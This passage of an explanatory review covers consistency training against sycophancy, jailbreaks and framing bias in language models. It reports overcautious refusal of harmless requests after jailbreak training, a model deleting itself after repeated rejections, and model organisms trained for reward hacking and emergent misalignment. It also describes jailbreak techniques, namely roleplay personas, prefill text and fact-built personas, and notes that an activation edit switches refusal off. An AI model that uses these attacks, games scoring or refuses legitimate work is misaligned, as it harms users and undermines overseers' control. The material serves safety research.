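| None | 57.5 | 93.8 |
| ACT | 38.1 | 88.3 |
| BCT | 5.7 | 75.5 |
| ACT and BCT together | 6.6 | 75.7 |

ACT reduced helpfulness less than BCT did, but it stopped only a third of the attacks that had worked before, while BCT stopped nine tenths. ACT did much better on the older Gemma 2 27B, where attack success on ClearHarm fell from 71.3% to 13.5% with no loss of helpfulness. Irpan and colleagues speculate that ACT teaches a model to recognise unsafe requests with few false alarms but many misses. They had expected ACT to be either too hard to train or far better than BCT, but they ended up recommending BCT.

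The two methods also produced different refusals. In one jailbreak, the user told Gemini to play a boastful expert who never refuses, and asked how to extract an ingredient for an illegal drug. The model refused flatly after BCT, while after ACT it stayed in character but only warned about the dangers. BCT trains on the exact wording of recorded refusals, which may explain why its refusals vary less.

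### Similar behaviour with different internal causes

Irpan and colleagues tracked the BCT and ACT losses while training Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy. The clean and wrapped activations moved further apart during BCT, and BCT's loss hardly fell during ACT. This suggests that the two methods changed the model in different ways, since otherwise each should have lowered the other's loss. Yet the two resulting models avoided the user's answer almost equally often (74.0% after BCT and 73.3% after ACT).

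So the BCT model gives its clean answer even though its internal state is less like the clean state than it was before training. It may have learned to correct for the cue rather than ignore it, though the distance between the two states isn't enough to establish that.

Networks other than language models can also behave similarly while differing internally. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compared pairs of small networks with different training histories. Their average accuracies were almost the same (98.6% and 98.5%), but their internal representations differed, and they disagreed on 2.7% of predictions.

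Internal differences matter most when something disturbs the model in a way that training did not cover. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, tested this on five open models that reason at length before answering. For each model they used about 100 pairs of a plain harmful request and a disguised version. The two versions had no wording in common at the end, so ACT matched only about six formatting tokens, just before the model starts to reason. BCT trained on the entire recorded response, including the reasoning. They then trained a separate attacker against each model:

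| Model | Attack success after ACT (%) | After BCT (%) | Untrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0 | 15 | 97 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1 | 1 | 94 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14 | 36 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 33 | 57 | 88 |

This reverses the ranking that Irpan and colleagues found. One possible reason is that BCT was trained here on few examples with long reasoning, whereas Irpan and colleagues used at least eight times as many pairs and switched Gemini's reasoning off. ACT also reduced general ability more, lowering MMLU scores by between 3 and 8 points, against at most 2.4 for BCT. MMLU doesn't measure over-refusal, so the full damage may be greater.

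In the most informative experiment, Shah and colleagues took jailbreaks that worked on the untrained model, copied that model's compliant reasoning into the trained model's reasoning section, and let the trained model write only the final answer. All five models trained with ACT still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of those trained with BCT complied. Apparently, BCT had made refusal depend on safe reasoning, while ACT had set it up before the reasoning began. The ACT version of Qwen3-8B still refused all 82 requests when the researchers also inserted the first sentence of a compliant answer.

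ACT seems to have taught these models something fairly simple. Shah and colleagues averaged the difference between the ACT model's activations and the untrained model's at the matched tokens, which gave one direction per layer. Adding this direction to the untrained Qwen3-8B made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the ACT model made that model comply with most jailbreaks. At moderate strength, adding the direction caused almost no refusals of harmless requests. Someone who can edit the model's activations can therefore switch the defence off.

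### Matching the parts of a layer

Each layer has two main parts. *Attention* moves information between tokens, and the *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) transforms the information at each token. In June 2026, Gautam and colleagues introduced a consistency method for each part. Both methods adjusted only the attention weights and kept the MLPs frozen.

*MLP consistency training* (MLPCT) compares the numbers inside the MLP on the two prompts:

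Loss = E[ 1 − cos( m(wrapped), m₀(clean) ) ]

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so the loss doesn't depend on their overall size. Since the MLP can't change, training has to change what attention passes to the MLP.

*Attention consistency training* (AttCT) penalises changes in how each attention head divides its attention among the current and earlier tokens, in shares that add up to 1. For example, a user's opinion might draw half of a head's attention away from the question. AttCT measures the change with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is zero for identical shares and stays finite when a token gets attention in one case and none in the other.

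The next table averages the results for five open models. The first two columns show the biased reasoning rate for wrong answers suggested by the user. The third shows how often the model sides with the user on questions about politics, philosophy and language research, where 50% would mean no sycophancy.

| Training | Held-out questions (points) | MMLU (points) | Agreement with user (%) | ClearHarm attack success (%) |
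|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 35.0 | 90.3 | 35.4 |
| BCT | 23.6 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 36.2 |
| ACT | 1.1 | 0.4 | 79.7 | – |
| MLPCT | 5.9 | 3.5 | 83.8 | 37.0 |
| AttCT | 0.5 | 2.7 | 83.9 | 27.0 |

(One of the paper's tables lists jailbreak results for ACT, but they are identical to BCT's, and another table says that ACT was not tested on jailbreaks.)

All three internal methods almost eliminated the effect of a suggested answer. The comparison with BCT probably overstates their advantage, because BCT did far worse here than in the experiments of Chua and colleagues and Irpan and colleagues. However, the agreement column shows that a model that no longer follows the user's hint on a multiple-choice question still sides with the user on most matters of opinion.

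AttCT was the only method that reduced jailbreaks on average, but its effect varied widely across models. It halved the attack success rate on the two Gemma models but raised it from 6% to 27% on Qwen3-4B, which had refused almost everything before training.

### Four other faults

Gautam and colleagues also applied consistency training to four faults beyond sycophancy and jailbreaks.

*Adopted personas.* A prompt can list harmless facts about a person, such as their birthplace and favourite food, until the model answers as that person. With 32 facts about a harmful figure, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model took on the identity 93% of the time and scored 11 out of 100 for the safety of its answers. The consistency training used facts about Hitler only. After BCT, the model adopted none of 44 personas and scored 100 on all of them, but this result is less impressive because the training questions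 included the four test questions. MLPCT also stopped the model from adopting personas, but it lowered the score for harmless ones, such as Einstein, from 90 to 60. ACT and AttCT worked only partly.

*Prefill attacks.* Here the attacker writes the opening words of the model's own response, for example "Yes, absolutely". The measure is how much this increases compliance with harmful requests:

| Model | Untrained (%) | BCT (%) | ACT (%) | AttCT (%) |
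|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 0 | 50 | 46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36 | 0 | 80 | 36 |

Internal matching fails here because the attacker's words come after the prompt, and later tokens can't affect earlier ones. The activations on the prompt are therefore identical with and without the attack, so the loss is zero from the start and the model learns nothing. A loss of zero shouldn't make Gemma worse either, so the 80% probably has some other cause in the training. BCT acts on the response, where the attack has its effect. Shah and colleagues trained ACT models on disguised requests, where the prompts differ, and those models did resist inserted text. ACT can apparently protect against this kind of attack even though it can't learn from examples of it.

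*Frustration.* When a user keeps replying that an answer is wrong, Gemma 3 27B starts to write as if in distress. After 20 rejections, 62% of its responses to general requests and 89% of its responses to maths puzzles scored at least 5 on a ten-point frustration scale. When the prompt offered a command the model could use to delete itself, it did so in 42% of conversations with general requests and 47% of those with maths puzzles. BCT cut the frustrated responses to zero and the deletions to 2% and 0%, respectively. The training targets were the model's answers to the original question without the rejections, some of which another model had rewritten for tone.

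After ACT, MLPCT or AttCT, between 85% and 95% of responses were frustrated. Gautam and colleagues argue that these methods have no proper target in this case, because the clean prompt contains only the question and nothing corresponding to the earlier answers and rejections. The harm may not be entirely specific to internal matching, because ordinary instruction training also raised the rate on general requests, to 78%. But the internal methods lowered the refusal rate on ClearHarm jailbreaks from 49% to between 34% and 39%, while ordinary instruction training raised it to 65%.

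*Conditional misalignment.* Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data, such as dangerous advice about extreme sports, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Developers can limit this with *inoculation prompting*, which adds a description of the fault to the prompt during training. The model then behaves well without the description, but restoring it brought the bad behaviour back in 29% to 40% of responses from three models. In *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting*, Gautam and Shah treated the description as a cue and trained with BCT on fewer than 200 examples, which reduced the rate almost to zero. When a prompt told the models to be malicious and evil, 11% to 17% of responses were still misaligned, compared with 60.1% for the original models. Gautam and Shah did not try the internal methods on this fault.

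In their summary, Gautam, Shah and colleagues recommend internal matching when every affected part of the wrapped prompt has a clean counterpart, and BCT when the fault develops over a response or a conversation. This rule fits the prefill and frustration results well. It fits the persona results less well. The persona facts come before an unchanged question, much like a jailbreak wrapper, so the rule would favour internal matching, but BCT did best.

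### Transfer between faults

Training against one fault sometimes changed another, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The reported rise in attack success from 49% to 87% after BCT for frustration, mentioned in the previous section, is probably a labelling mistake. The paper's main table gives these figures as attack success, but an appendix gives them as the share of jailbreaks that the model *refused*. Neil Shah's own account of the experiment, *Gemma gets help mitigating frustration and self deletion*, also reports them as refusals. If he is right, the training made the model much more resistant to jailbreaks.

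A second claim has a similar problem. Gautam and colleagues report that MLPCT against sycophancy reduced the effect of prefill attacks on Gemma from 52% to 34%. But in the prefill table above, 52% is Llama's starting figure and Gemma's is 36%. With 50 test prompts, the difference between 36% and 34% is one prompt.

Some transfer, both helpful and harmful, survives these corrections. BCT on jailbreaks cut the average frustration score from 4.50 to 0.81 and reduced sycophancy, even though it did not reduce jailbreaks. But BCT for frustration made the model easier to push into a persona when the facts came after the question, and its average safety score over five harmful figures fell from 77.8 to 48.0. The researchers think the model had learned to cooperate calmly with whatever the user asked.

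### A shared internal correction

Gautam and colleagues measured the average shift in Gemma 3 4B's activations after training on sycophancy with each method. The shifts from ACT, MLPCT and AttCT pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.75 at the attention output of a middle layer and 0.79 at the MLP output. The cosine between BCT's shift and the others was near zero in that layer and negative in a deeper one. Ordinary fine-tuning did not produce the shared direction either.

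The researchers then copied a single layer's activation from the ACT model into the untrained model. They used only questions where the ACT model answered correctly and the untrained model followed the user's wrong suggestion. The copy corrected 78% of the untrained model's answers, so a large part of ACT's effect passes through one place in the network. Blocking the change in the residual stream cancelled the effect of all four methods. This finding is weaker, because layers pass information to one another through the residual stream, so almost any change would have to travel through it.

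The contrast with BCT is also tentative. BCT had barely reduced sycophancy on this model (its effect on MMLU went from 52.0 points to 52.4), so its direction may reflect a training run that did not work. The earlier measurements by Irpan and colleagues are better evidence that the two approaches differ, because both methods worked there.

### Is a matched state evidence of a disposition?

A disposition is a tendency that holds beyond the cases someone has checked. A model in exactly the same state with and without a cue would have to respond the same way, whatever the cue was. ACT falls short of this in two ways.

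First, it matches activations only at the end of the prompt. The activations on the cue stay as they were, and the model can still attend to them while it writes. Irpan and colleagues offer this as one explanation for the errors that remained after full patching.

Second, two sets of activations can be close together and still differ in an important way. The loss weights every number in the activations equally, but Shah and colleagues could switch refusal on and off with one direction. Training could remove 99% of the squared distance and leave the 1% that determines the answer. In relapse tests by Gupta and colleagues, models trained with ACT and AttCT partly returned to following the cue, though some of these results were inconclusive.

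Even a perfect match would only reproduce the clean state, including its faults, so Africa and Mani tried ACT on models that researchers had trained to have faults.

Internal matching therefore gives somewhat better grounds for inferring a disposition, but only for cues in the prompt, and the low loss does not provide those grounds. The best evidence is that ACT models kept refusing after Shah and colleagues replaced their reasoning, a disturbance absent from training. Developers could run the same test on a model trained by any method.

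## Does the model learn which cues matter, or only to ignore them?

A user who suggests an answer is sometimes right. A model trained on such suggestions could learn to follow one only when the user probably knows better, or it could learn to discount anything that looks like a suggestion. Either lesson would keep a mistaken user from changing the model's answer about helium. Most tests of consistency training use only wrong suggestions, so they can't show which lesson the model learned. Irpan and colleagues also used only wrong suggestions in their sycophancy training.

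### A hint that is right half the time

Imagine 100 questions. Without help, the model answers 60 correctly and is sure of them. It answers the other 40 wrongly and is unsure. A user then hints at an answer to every question. The table compares three policies, first when all the hints are wrong and then when half of them are right in each group of questions. (Wrong hints never happen to match the model's own wrong answer.)

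| Policy | Correct answers if all hints are wrong | Correct answers if half are right | Answers changed by the hint if half are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every hint | 0 | 50 | 70 |
| Ignore every hint | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Follow hints only when unsure | 60 | 80 | 40 |

The last two policies score the same when every hint is wrong. When half the hints are right, a model that follows them only when unsure answers 20 more questions correctly, because some hints give it answers it could not have found alone.

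The last column is the disagreement rate, which consistency training pushes towards zero. A policy that ignores every hint reaches zero, but the policy with the most correct answers changes its answer on 40 questions. Adding correct hints to the training data doesn't help, because the objective compares the model's answer only with its answer without the hint.

### Correct cues lose their influence too

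Gupta and colleagues tested this in October 2026. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with four methods (BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT), all on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a suggested answer. They then gave the models 400 new questions, with six wordings of the suggestion at four positions in the prompt.

The effects of wrong and correct cues were measured separately. The first measure is how often a wrong cue makes the model give the suggested answer to questions it answers correctly without a cue. The second is how often a correct cue leads it to the right answer on questions it answers wrongly without one. A model that follows cues only when unsure would score 0% on the first measure and 100% on the second.

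The first two columns of figures show how many percentage points each rate fell, averaged over wordings and positions. The last two show how much of the effect of wrong cues each method removed with the cue at the start of the prompt, as in training, and with it at the end.

| Model | Method | Fall for wrong cues (points) | Fall for correct cues (points) | Effect removed, cue at start (%) | Effect removed, cue at end (%) |
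|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | BCT | 30.4 | 38.4 | 95.1 | 18.0 |
| | ACT | 25.2 | 30.9 | 92.0 | 9.3 |
| | AttCT | 21.2 | 28.0 | 91.2 | 2.5 |
| | RMCT | 37.7 | 41.6 | 92.4 | 38.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BCT | 4.1 | 14.6 | 72.0 | −20.7 |
| | ACT | 18.6 | 24.7 | 92.5 | 7.1 |
| | AttCT | 17.1 | 23.2 | 92.0 | 5.4 |
| | RMCT | 38.0 | 47.3 | 97.3 | 61.5 |

Gupta and colleagues would have called a method *selective* if correct cues had lost at most half as much influence as wrong ones, but in every row they lost more than half as much. The untrained models followed correct cues more often than wrong ones, so correct cues had more influence to lose, and the two losses were about equal as proportions of their starting values. The exception is BCT on Llama, which barely reduced the influence of wrong cues but still weakened correct ones.

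The researchers also tested correct and wrong cues on the same questions, all of which the model gets wrong without a cue. With the cue before the answer options, the untrained models followed 58% to 66% of correct cues and 56% to 59% of wrong ones. After training, they followed 5% to 24% of correct cues and 4% to 17% of wrong ones. It would be hard for any model to distinguish the two much better here, because a sentence such as "I believe the answer is B" gives no reason to believe B, and the model can't work out the answer itself. The comparison in the table is fairer, because a model could pass it just by recognising when its own answer is uncertain.

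The training data also gave the models no reason to weigh the cues. Only 239 of the 1,213 suggestions were correct, about as many as random picks would produce, so ignoring them was sensible. Even when a suggestion was correct, BCT's target, the model's clean answer, often contradicted it, in 144 of the 239 cases for Gemma and 114 for Llama.

### The effect depends on where the cue stands

Most of the protection disappeared when the cue moved to the end of the prompt. ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of the cue's effect there, and BCT made Llama follow wrong cues *more* often than before training. RMCT on Llama held up best. RMCT's result on Gemma is inflated because the model had come to answer (D) most of the time, which made it appear to resist cues for any other letter. By a stricter count, RMCT reduced the effect of cues at the end of the prompt by 10% on Gemma.

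Cue strength doesn't explain the difference, although cues at the end are also stronger before training. The untrained Gemma followed 88% of wrong cues at the end and 49% at the start. But when Gupta and colleagues compared only cues that the untrained Llama followed at similar rates, ACT still removed 82% of the effect of cues placed before the answer options and 17% of the effect of those placed after.

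The cue's wording mattered much less than its position. When the cue came before the options, three wordings that never appeared in training lost about as much influence as three from the same family as the training cues. So the models had learned something broader than a list of phrases, but it depended on where the cue appeared in the prompt. This is probably because a cue at the start affects how the model processes the whole question, and training can correct that. When the cue comes last, the model has already processed the question without it, so the correction has little effect.

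### Training on better targets

If the objective does not depend on whether a cue is right, developers could try to build that information into the targets. Gupta and colleagues tried two ways of doing this with BCT.

The first treats the cue as evidence. The researchers took the probability that the model gave each option without the cue, multiplied it by 0.8 for the suggested option and by about 0.07 for each of the other three, and sampled the target from the result. If the model gives the suggested option a probability of 10%, the target follows the cue 57% of the time. If the model is almost sure of another option and gives the suggested one only 1%, the target follows the cue 11% of the time. This is close to following the cue only when the model is unsure.

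The second version uses the answer key. It keeps the model's own answer when that is right, replaces a wrong answer when the cue is right, and drops the remaining questions.

The next table shows the results on Gemma, along with three other variants:

| Training | Fall for wrong cues (points) | Fall for correct cues (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Own answers, no cues in the prompts | 16.2 | 16.9 |
| Targets treat the cue as 80% reliable | 19.1 | 27.6 |
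| Targets use the answer key | 22.9 | 24.3 |
| Standard BCT | 30.4 | 38.4 |
| BCT with cues at all four positions | 53.4 | 66.8 |
| BCT that trains on the response only | 56.5 | 65.2 |

Neither version made the model selective. They weakened the whole effect, so wrong cues kept more of their influence along with the correct ones.

The first row is a control. Fine-tuning Gemma on its own answers, without any cues, achieved about half of what BCT did, so much of BCT's effect on this model has nothing to do with learning about cues. (On Llama, the same control made the model follow cues more.)

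The last two rows show that BCT's effect need not depend on the cue's position. Varying the position in training, as in the original recipe, removed 93% of the effect of wrong cues at the end of the prompt on Gemma. Training only on the response, as Irpan and colleagues did, removed 85% of that effect, even though every training cue came first. But these two variants also weakened the effect of correct cues the most.

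These targets did not teach models which cues matter, but reinforcement learning may be able to. Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2026), who trained models on cues that were right half the time and rewarded correct answers. Those models kept their performance when the cue was right. In the example at the start of this section, such a reward would favour following hints only when unsure, by 80 to 60. But it requires an answer key, and the main attraction of consistency training is that it doesn't need one.

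### The same heads still carry the cue

Gupta and colleagues also looked inside the models. Their earlier work had found a small *circuit* of attention heads that exists before any chatbot training. Some of these heads attend from the answer position to the suggested letter, and others carry its influence to the answer.

They patched these heads with their activations from the clean prompt in cases where a cue still caused an error after training. This corrected between 60% and 91% of the errors, depending on the model and method, compared with 82% for the untrained Gemma and 65% for the untrained Llama. Patching random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. So when a trained model still follows a cue, the cue mostly influences it through the same heads as before training.

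The circuit may still have contributed to the improvement, because patching examines only the cases that training failed to fix, most of which involved kinds of cue that were absent from training. To see where the improvement came from, the researchers copied attention weights from the trained models into the untrained ones, one block of layers at a time. For ACT and AttCT, each of the two blocks before the circuit reproduced between 49% and 73% of the improvement by itself, while the layers after it reproduced at most 8%. These methods seem to have reduced the signal that reaches the circuit, as one would expect if the model had learned to give cues less weight. There is no sign of a new step that checks whether a cue is right.

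### How far the study reaches

The experiments cover two small models in one setting. The models answered with a single letter, so they couldn't reason about a suggestion before accepting it, although BCT and RMCT were both designed for answers with reasoning. Gupta and colleagues chose the learning rates by a score that never rewards following a correct cue. Only 14 of the 27 scored outcomes matched the predictions they wrote down in advance. The results did confirm their predictions that every method would weaken correct cues and that the circuit would still carry Llama's remaining errors, but those predictions did not include the comparison of how much each kind of cue lost.

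Gupta and colleagues cite work by Haoran Tang and Rajiv Khanna (2026), who trained two larger models that do reason, each with 32 billion parameters, on targets equivalent to BCT's. These models also became less willing to agree with a user who suggested the correct answer. The lack of selectivity is therefore probably not just a product of small models and one-letter answers. It also follows from the objective, so it is more believable than it would be from two small models' results alone. The position effect has less support, because it varied so much with the method and the training recipe.

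How much this loss matters depends on who gives the hint. The model loses little by ignoring a stranger's guess at an exam question, but a doctor's suspected diagnosis is real evidence.

### Someone has to decide which differences are irrelevant

Consistency training doesn't need a set of correct answers, but someone must decide which prompts are equivalent. Pres and colleagues formally define sycophancy using pairs of prompts that are "semantically equivalent but differ in revealed user preference", so a developer has to judge which pairs fit that description before training can start. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that people must choose the clean prompts and the ways of wrapping them, and they warn that a model might generalise wrongly "by ignoring too much information".

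A developer who declares two prompts equivalent is restricting how the model may answer them. A question with four options has 16 possible pairs of answers to the clean and wrapped prompts. Invariance rules out the 12 pairs in which the answers differ, and the model's clean answer determines which of the remaining four applies. If the cue should have changed the answer, the right pair is among those 12. A consistency relation therefore partly specifies how the model should behave, by limiting what the answer may depend on without specifying which answer is correct.

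Nobody would dispute the choice in simple cases such as the helium question. The choice is harder when the two prompts differ in wording that is itself meaningful.

### Framing bias

A *framing effect* is a change in a response caused by how a question is worded, when the evidence and the fact it determines stay the same. The term comes from psychology, where Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1981 that people reverse their choices when the same options are described differently. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) gives a minimal example of two framings with the same meaning, "A is better than B" and "B is worse than A". Unlike sycophancy, a framing effect doesn't require anyone to express an opinion.

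The effect can be very large. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) compared two logically equivalent versions of one scenario, with 1,640 responses to each. Models chose option B in 4.3% of responses to the first version and 68.8% of responses to the second. A different scenario might have produced a much smaller gap.

*FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of questions. It asked nine open models about 594 real or realistic cases from law, medicine and finance, wording the question about each case in dozens of ways. In one case, a person wants to sue a national chain whose local shop has closed, and the models had to say whether this is a question about courts. The wordings included "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?" No model answered every yes-or-no version correctly for any case.

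That result is less bad than it sounds, because the models got only 52% to 61% of individual yes-or-no questions right, when guessing would give 50%, so a perfect score on more than 50 versions was unlikely. The multiple-choice questions are more informative. Accuracy was 55% to 62% with neutral wording, 70% to 90% when the prompt was biased towards the right option, and 48% to 62% when it was biased towards a wrong one. For two of the nine models, misleading prompts did not lower accuracy on average. Larger models were also harder to mislead. When the question named a wrong option, Llama 3.1 8B was right 34% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B was right 61% of the time.

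Models also change their answers when a prompt is reworded without changing its framing, so a study of framing needs a baseline. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary paraphrases as that baseline. It tested three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on choices between two actions in moral dilemmas, medical emergencies, court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. Reframing the scenario or the options changed 28.6% of decisions on average, while paraphrases changed about 18%. The strongest kind of reframing, which emphasised different values, changed 36% to 47%. More vivid descriptions had no more effect than a paraphrase.

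### When are two framings equivalent?

Hwang and colleagues designed their reframings to preserve the facts, and used a language model to filter out those that did not. But in their own illustration, a case about whether to remove a post, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". A moderator would need to know whether the ideology is harmful, and the second description leaves that open. A model that removes the first post and keeps the second may be responding correctly to that difference. Another kind of reframing describes one option by its short-term consequences and the other by its long-term ones, and timing matters to many decisions.

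Lim and colleagues run into the same difficulty. They treat "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men" as two framings of one stereotype, though someone could consistently accept one and reject the other. This hardly matters here, because a fair model should endorse neither. But that reason for treating the pair alike is a judgement about fairness that doesn't follow from logic alone.

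Rewordings that changed the meaning also caused many of the false alarms in Cho and colleagues' tests. A false alarm in a test wastes some of a reviewer's time, but in training each one teaches the model to ignore a difference it was right to notice.

The studies of framing have mostly tried remedies other than consistency training. Lim and colleagues ask the model to consider the opposite framing, write guidelines for a fair answer and revise its response. On one test of social stereotypes, this reduced the difference in bias between framings by 92%. Hwang and colleagues found that simpler instructions made their models more sensitive to framing, so they edited the models' activations instead.

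### Training political framing away

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) did train on framing in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They are concerned that a model can favour one political side without stating a view. In their main example, a user asks GPT-5.5 to attack a religion. The model lists ten charges against Christianity, but it declines to attack Islam and offers a narrower critique that distinguishes ordinary believers from extremists. Each response would be defensible on its own.

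One evaluation uses 50 pairs of political topics, such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights, and scores models on two measures. *Sentiment consistency* is how similar the model's tone and emphasis are for the two sides. *Helpfulness consistency* is how directly and fully it answers.

A model can cheat on either measure. If it hedges everything, its treatment of the two sides is perfectly balanced and useless. If it enthusiastically argues whatever the user asks for, it is helpful to both sides but manipulative each time. Phan and colleagues therefore trained on both. For the sentiment prompts, the reward is a product:

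reward = (balance of the framing) × (helpfulness)

A useless response earns nothing, however balanced it is. Training on about 1,000 prompts raised Qwen3-14B's score from 20.9% to 61.5% on sentiment and from 51.6% to 95.1% on helpfulness. Grok 4.1 Fast, the best commercial model tested, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. Training also raised Qwen3-14B's score from 82% to 98% on a separate public test of whether a model helps both political sides equally.

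This is good evidence that training can reduce uneven framing. It is also a clear case of a relation that contains a specification. During training, the judge scores each response against two reference texts on the same topic, one written to lean left and one to lean right, and gives the highest reward to the midpoint. It never compares the model's answers to the two sides of a pair. The reference texts therefore define what "balanced" means, and Phan and colleagues point out that if they are lopsided, the trained model will be too. The helpfulness score is an average over single responses, so it isn't really a measure of consistency. It serves as the ordinary objective that Pres and colleagues recommend adding to rule out trivial solutions.

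The choice of pairs matters as well. Obama and Reagan held the same office but did different things, so a fair assessment of their records need not be equally harsh on both. Phan and colleagues say that their objective targets only the contested gap between left-leaning and right-leaning framings and leaves points of consensus alone. That aim is reasonable, but someone still has to decide what counts as contested.

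### Context that should change the answer

People often add facts about themselves that look just like cues. Whether these should matter depends on the request:

| Added text | Should not change | Should change |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm a nurse." | The boiling point of water | How technical an explanation of a drug is |
| "I'm ten years old." | Whether 91 is a prime number | Which films the model recommends |
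| "I live in Ontario." | The date of the French Revolution | Advice about a tenancy dispute |
| "It's for a novel." | A refusal to explain how to make nerve gas | Whether to write a death threat |

Every phrase in the table is relevant to some request, so a list of irrelevant phrases wouldn't work. Developers have to choose the cue and the request together.

Sometimes only part of the response should stay the same. A ten-year-old and an adult should both learn that 91 is 7 × 13, but the child needs a simpler explanation. BCT trains the model to reproduce the full clean response, so training on this pair would remove the simpler explanation along with any change in the answer. Training that required only the final answers to match would let the explanations differ.

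Expertise is the hardest case, because it is relevant and easy to fake. The models tested by Ravikiran and Vohra gave experts more weight, which is reasonable, but they were wrong to abandon correct answers because of a claim of expertise. Training them to ignore such claims would fix those errors but make the models worse at learning from real experts.

### Over-refusal as too wide an invariance

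The same problem may explain why models refuse more harmless requests after jailbreak training. After Irpan and colleagues filtered their jailbreak data, the target for every wrapped prompt was a refusal. A model could meet this objective by ignoring the wrapper and responding to the request inside. It could also refuse everything that resembles the training prompts. That invariance would be too broad, because the model would ignore whether the request could hurt anyone.

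When a novelist asks a model to write a villain's death threat, the fictional setting makes the request harmless. A model that has learned to discount fictional settings treats this request like any other request for a death threat and refuses.

The results for Gemini fit this reading fairly well, because the damage is clearest on prompts that look like the training data. For harmless requests that imitate the form of a jailbreak, the confidence interval for the share answered fell from 95% to 100% before BCT to between 64% and 82% after it. On XSTest, where the requests merely sound alarming, the intervals before and after BCT overlap.

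However, the model may instead have learned that a wrapper is a sign of harm, which would explain the result equally well. It would then still be responding to the cue, only in the opposite direction. One could separate the two explanations by putting harmless requests that the model answers in plain form inside jailbreak wrappers. A model that ignores wrappers would still answer, while one that treats them as a warning would refuse, which would be a failure of invariance rather than an excess of it. Irpan and colleagues did not report such a comparison. Training on pairs of plain and wrapped harmless requests, with the helpful answer as the target, should reduce both problems.

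### What transfer shows

Defenders of consistency training can point out that it does more than make a model memorise particular phrases. BCT reduced several biases that Chua and colleagues had left out of training, and models trained with OPCT withstood almost all attacks by an attacker that kept adapting to them. Gupta and colleagues' results on unfamiliar wordings also support this.

This is good evidence against memorisation, but it doesn't show that the models learned to weigh cues. A model that ignores every suggestion would transfer perfectly to new kinds of wrong suggestion, and a model that refuses everything would defeat every adaptive attack. The transfer tests used cues that pointed to wrong answers and the attacks carried harmful requests, so ignoring the added text was always the best response.

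Training that transfers more broadly can also reduce the influence of correct cues more. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments on Gemma, the BCT variants that transferred best to untrained kinds of cue were those with varied positions and with training only on responses. Both reduced the influence of correct cues by more than 65 points, compared with 38 under standard BCT.

This drawback is easier to accept for jailbreaks. No roleplay frame makes instructions for a nerve agent safe, so a model that ignores the frame does worse only on harmless requests. But many suggestions and corrections from users are right, so a developer who trains a model to resist them should also test it on correct ones, at several positions in the prompt. This requires an answer key, but only for the test questions.

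## What happens when the model's own answers are already bad?

BCT and ACT train a model to behave the same way with a cue as it does without one. This helps only if its behaviour without the cue is good. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 10% of its answers to plain requests and in 40% when the user adds a cue. Training that works perfectly lowers the rate with the cue to 10%. But if the model starts at 40% on plain requests and 10% with the cue, the same training raises the rate with the cue to 40%. Irpan and colleagues warn that a developer could make a model consistently unsafe in this way, so they filtered their jailbreak data.

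Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, trained faults into models on purpose, applied consistency training, and measured whether the faults shrank or grew. Researchers call a model with a deliberate fault a *model organism*, after the animals biologists study because they are convenient for experiments.

### Four faults

The researchers fine-tuned copies of seven open models, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, to give each copy one of four faults. They trained each fault five times in each of the five smaller models and once in each of the two largest, producing 108 fine-tuned models.

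*Reward hacking* means exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing the task. The test had 24 tasks where this was possible. For example, a model could write code that passes only the known test cases, or choose the most lenient grader.

*Emergent misalignment* is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on narrow harmful data. Here the data was risky financial advice. The test had 56 open-ended questions, many unrelated to money, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world.

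A *spurious correlation* is a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data. The models rated restaurant reviews, and in training the reviews that mentioned "ambiance" were always positive. The test reversed this pattern, so a model that relied on the word got the rating wrong.

For *sycophancy*, the models trained on about 20 greatest-common-divisor problems in which a user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. In the test, the user proposed a wrong answer. The training method comes from *Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, which found that a small Gemma model trained on such data also began to confirm wrong claims about capital cities and medicine, even though none of its training examples had confirmed a wrong answer.

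### From a faulty model to a retrained one

In phase 1 of the experiment, the researchers created the organism. In phase 2, the organism answered new prompts, and a consistency method turned its answers into training targets. In phase 3, the researchers fine-tuned the organism on those targets. They then compared how often the fault appeared after phase 1 and after phase 3.

Five of the seven methods fit this pattern:

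- *Self-confidence* generates three answers and keeps the one whose tokens the model considers most probable on average.
- *Diverse decoding* generates three answers with different procedures for choosing tokens, and a separate ranking model picks one.
- *Multi-view consistency* keeps an answer only if it matches what the model says when it reasons step by step or replies in a structured format.
- *Self-refinement* asks the model to improve its own draft.
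- *Self-rewarding* asks the model to score its own answer from 0 to 5, and puts the score in front of the answer.

In the self-confidence method, for instance, a reward-hacking Llama 3.1 8B answered 500 prompts three times each and was then trained on the 500 answers it was most confident in, with no check on whether those answers were honest.

BCT and ACT were the other two methods. They skip the labelling phase and train directly on pairs of clean and wrapped prompts.

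### The same training reduced some faults and increased others

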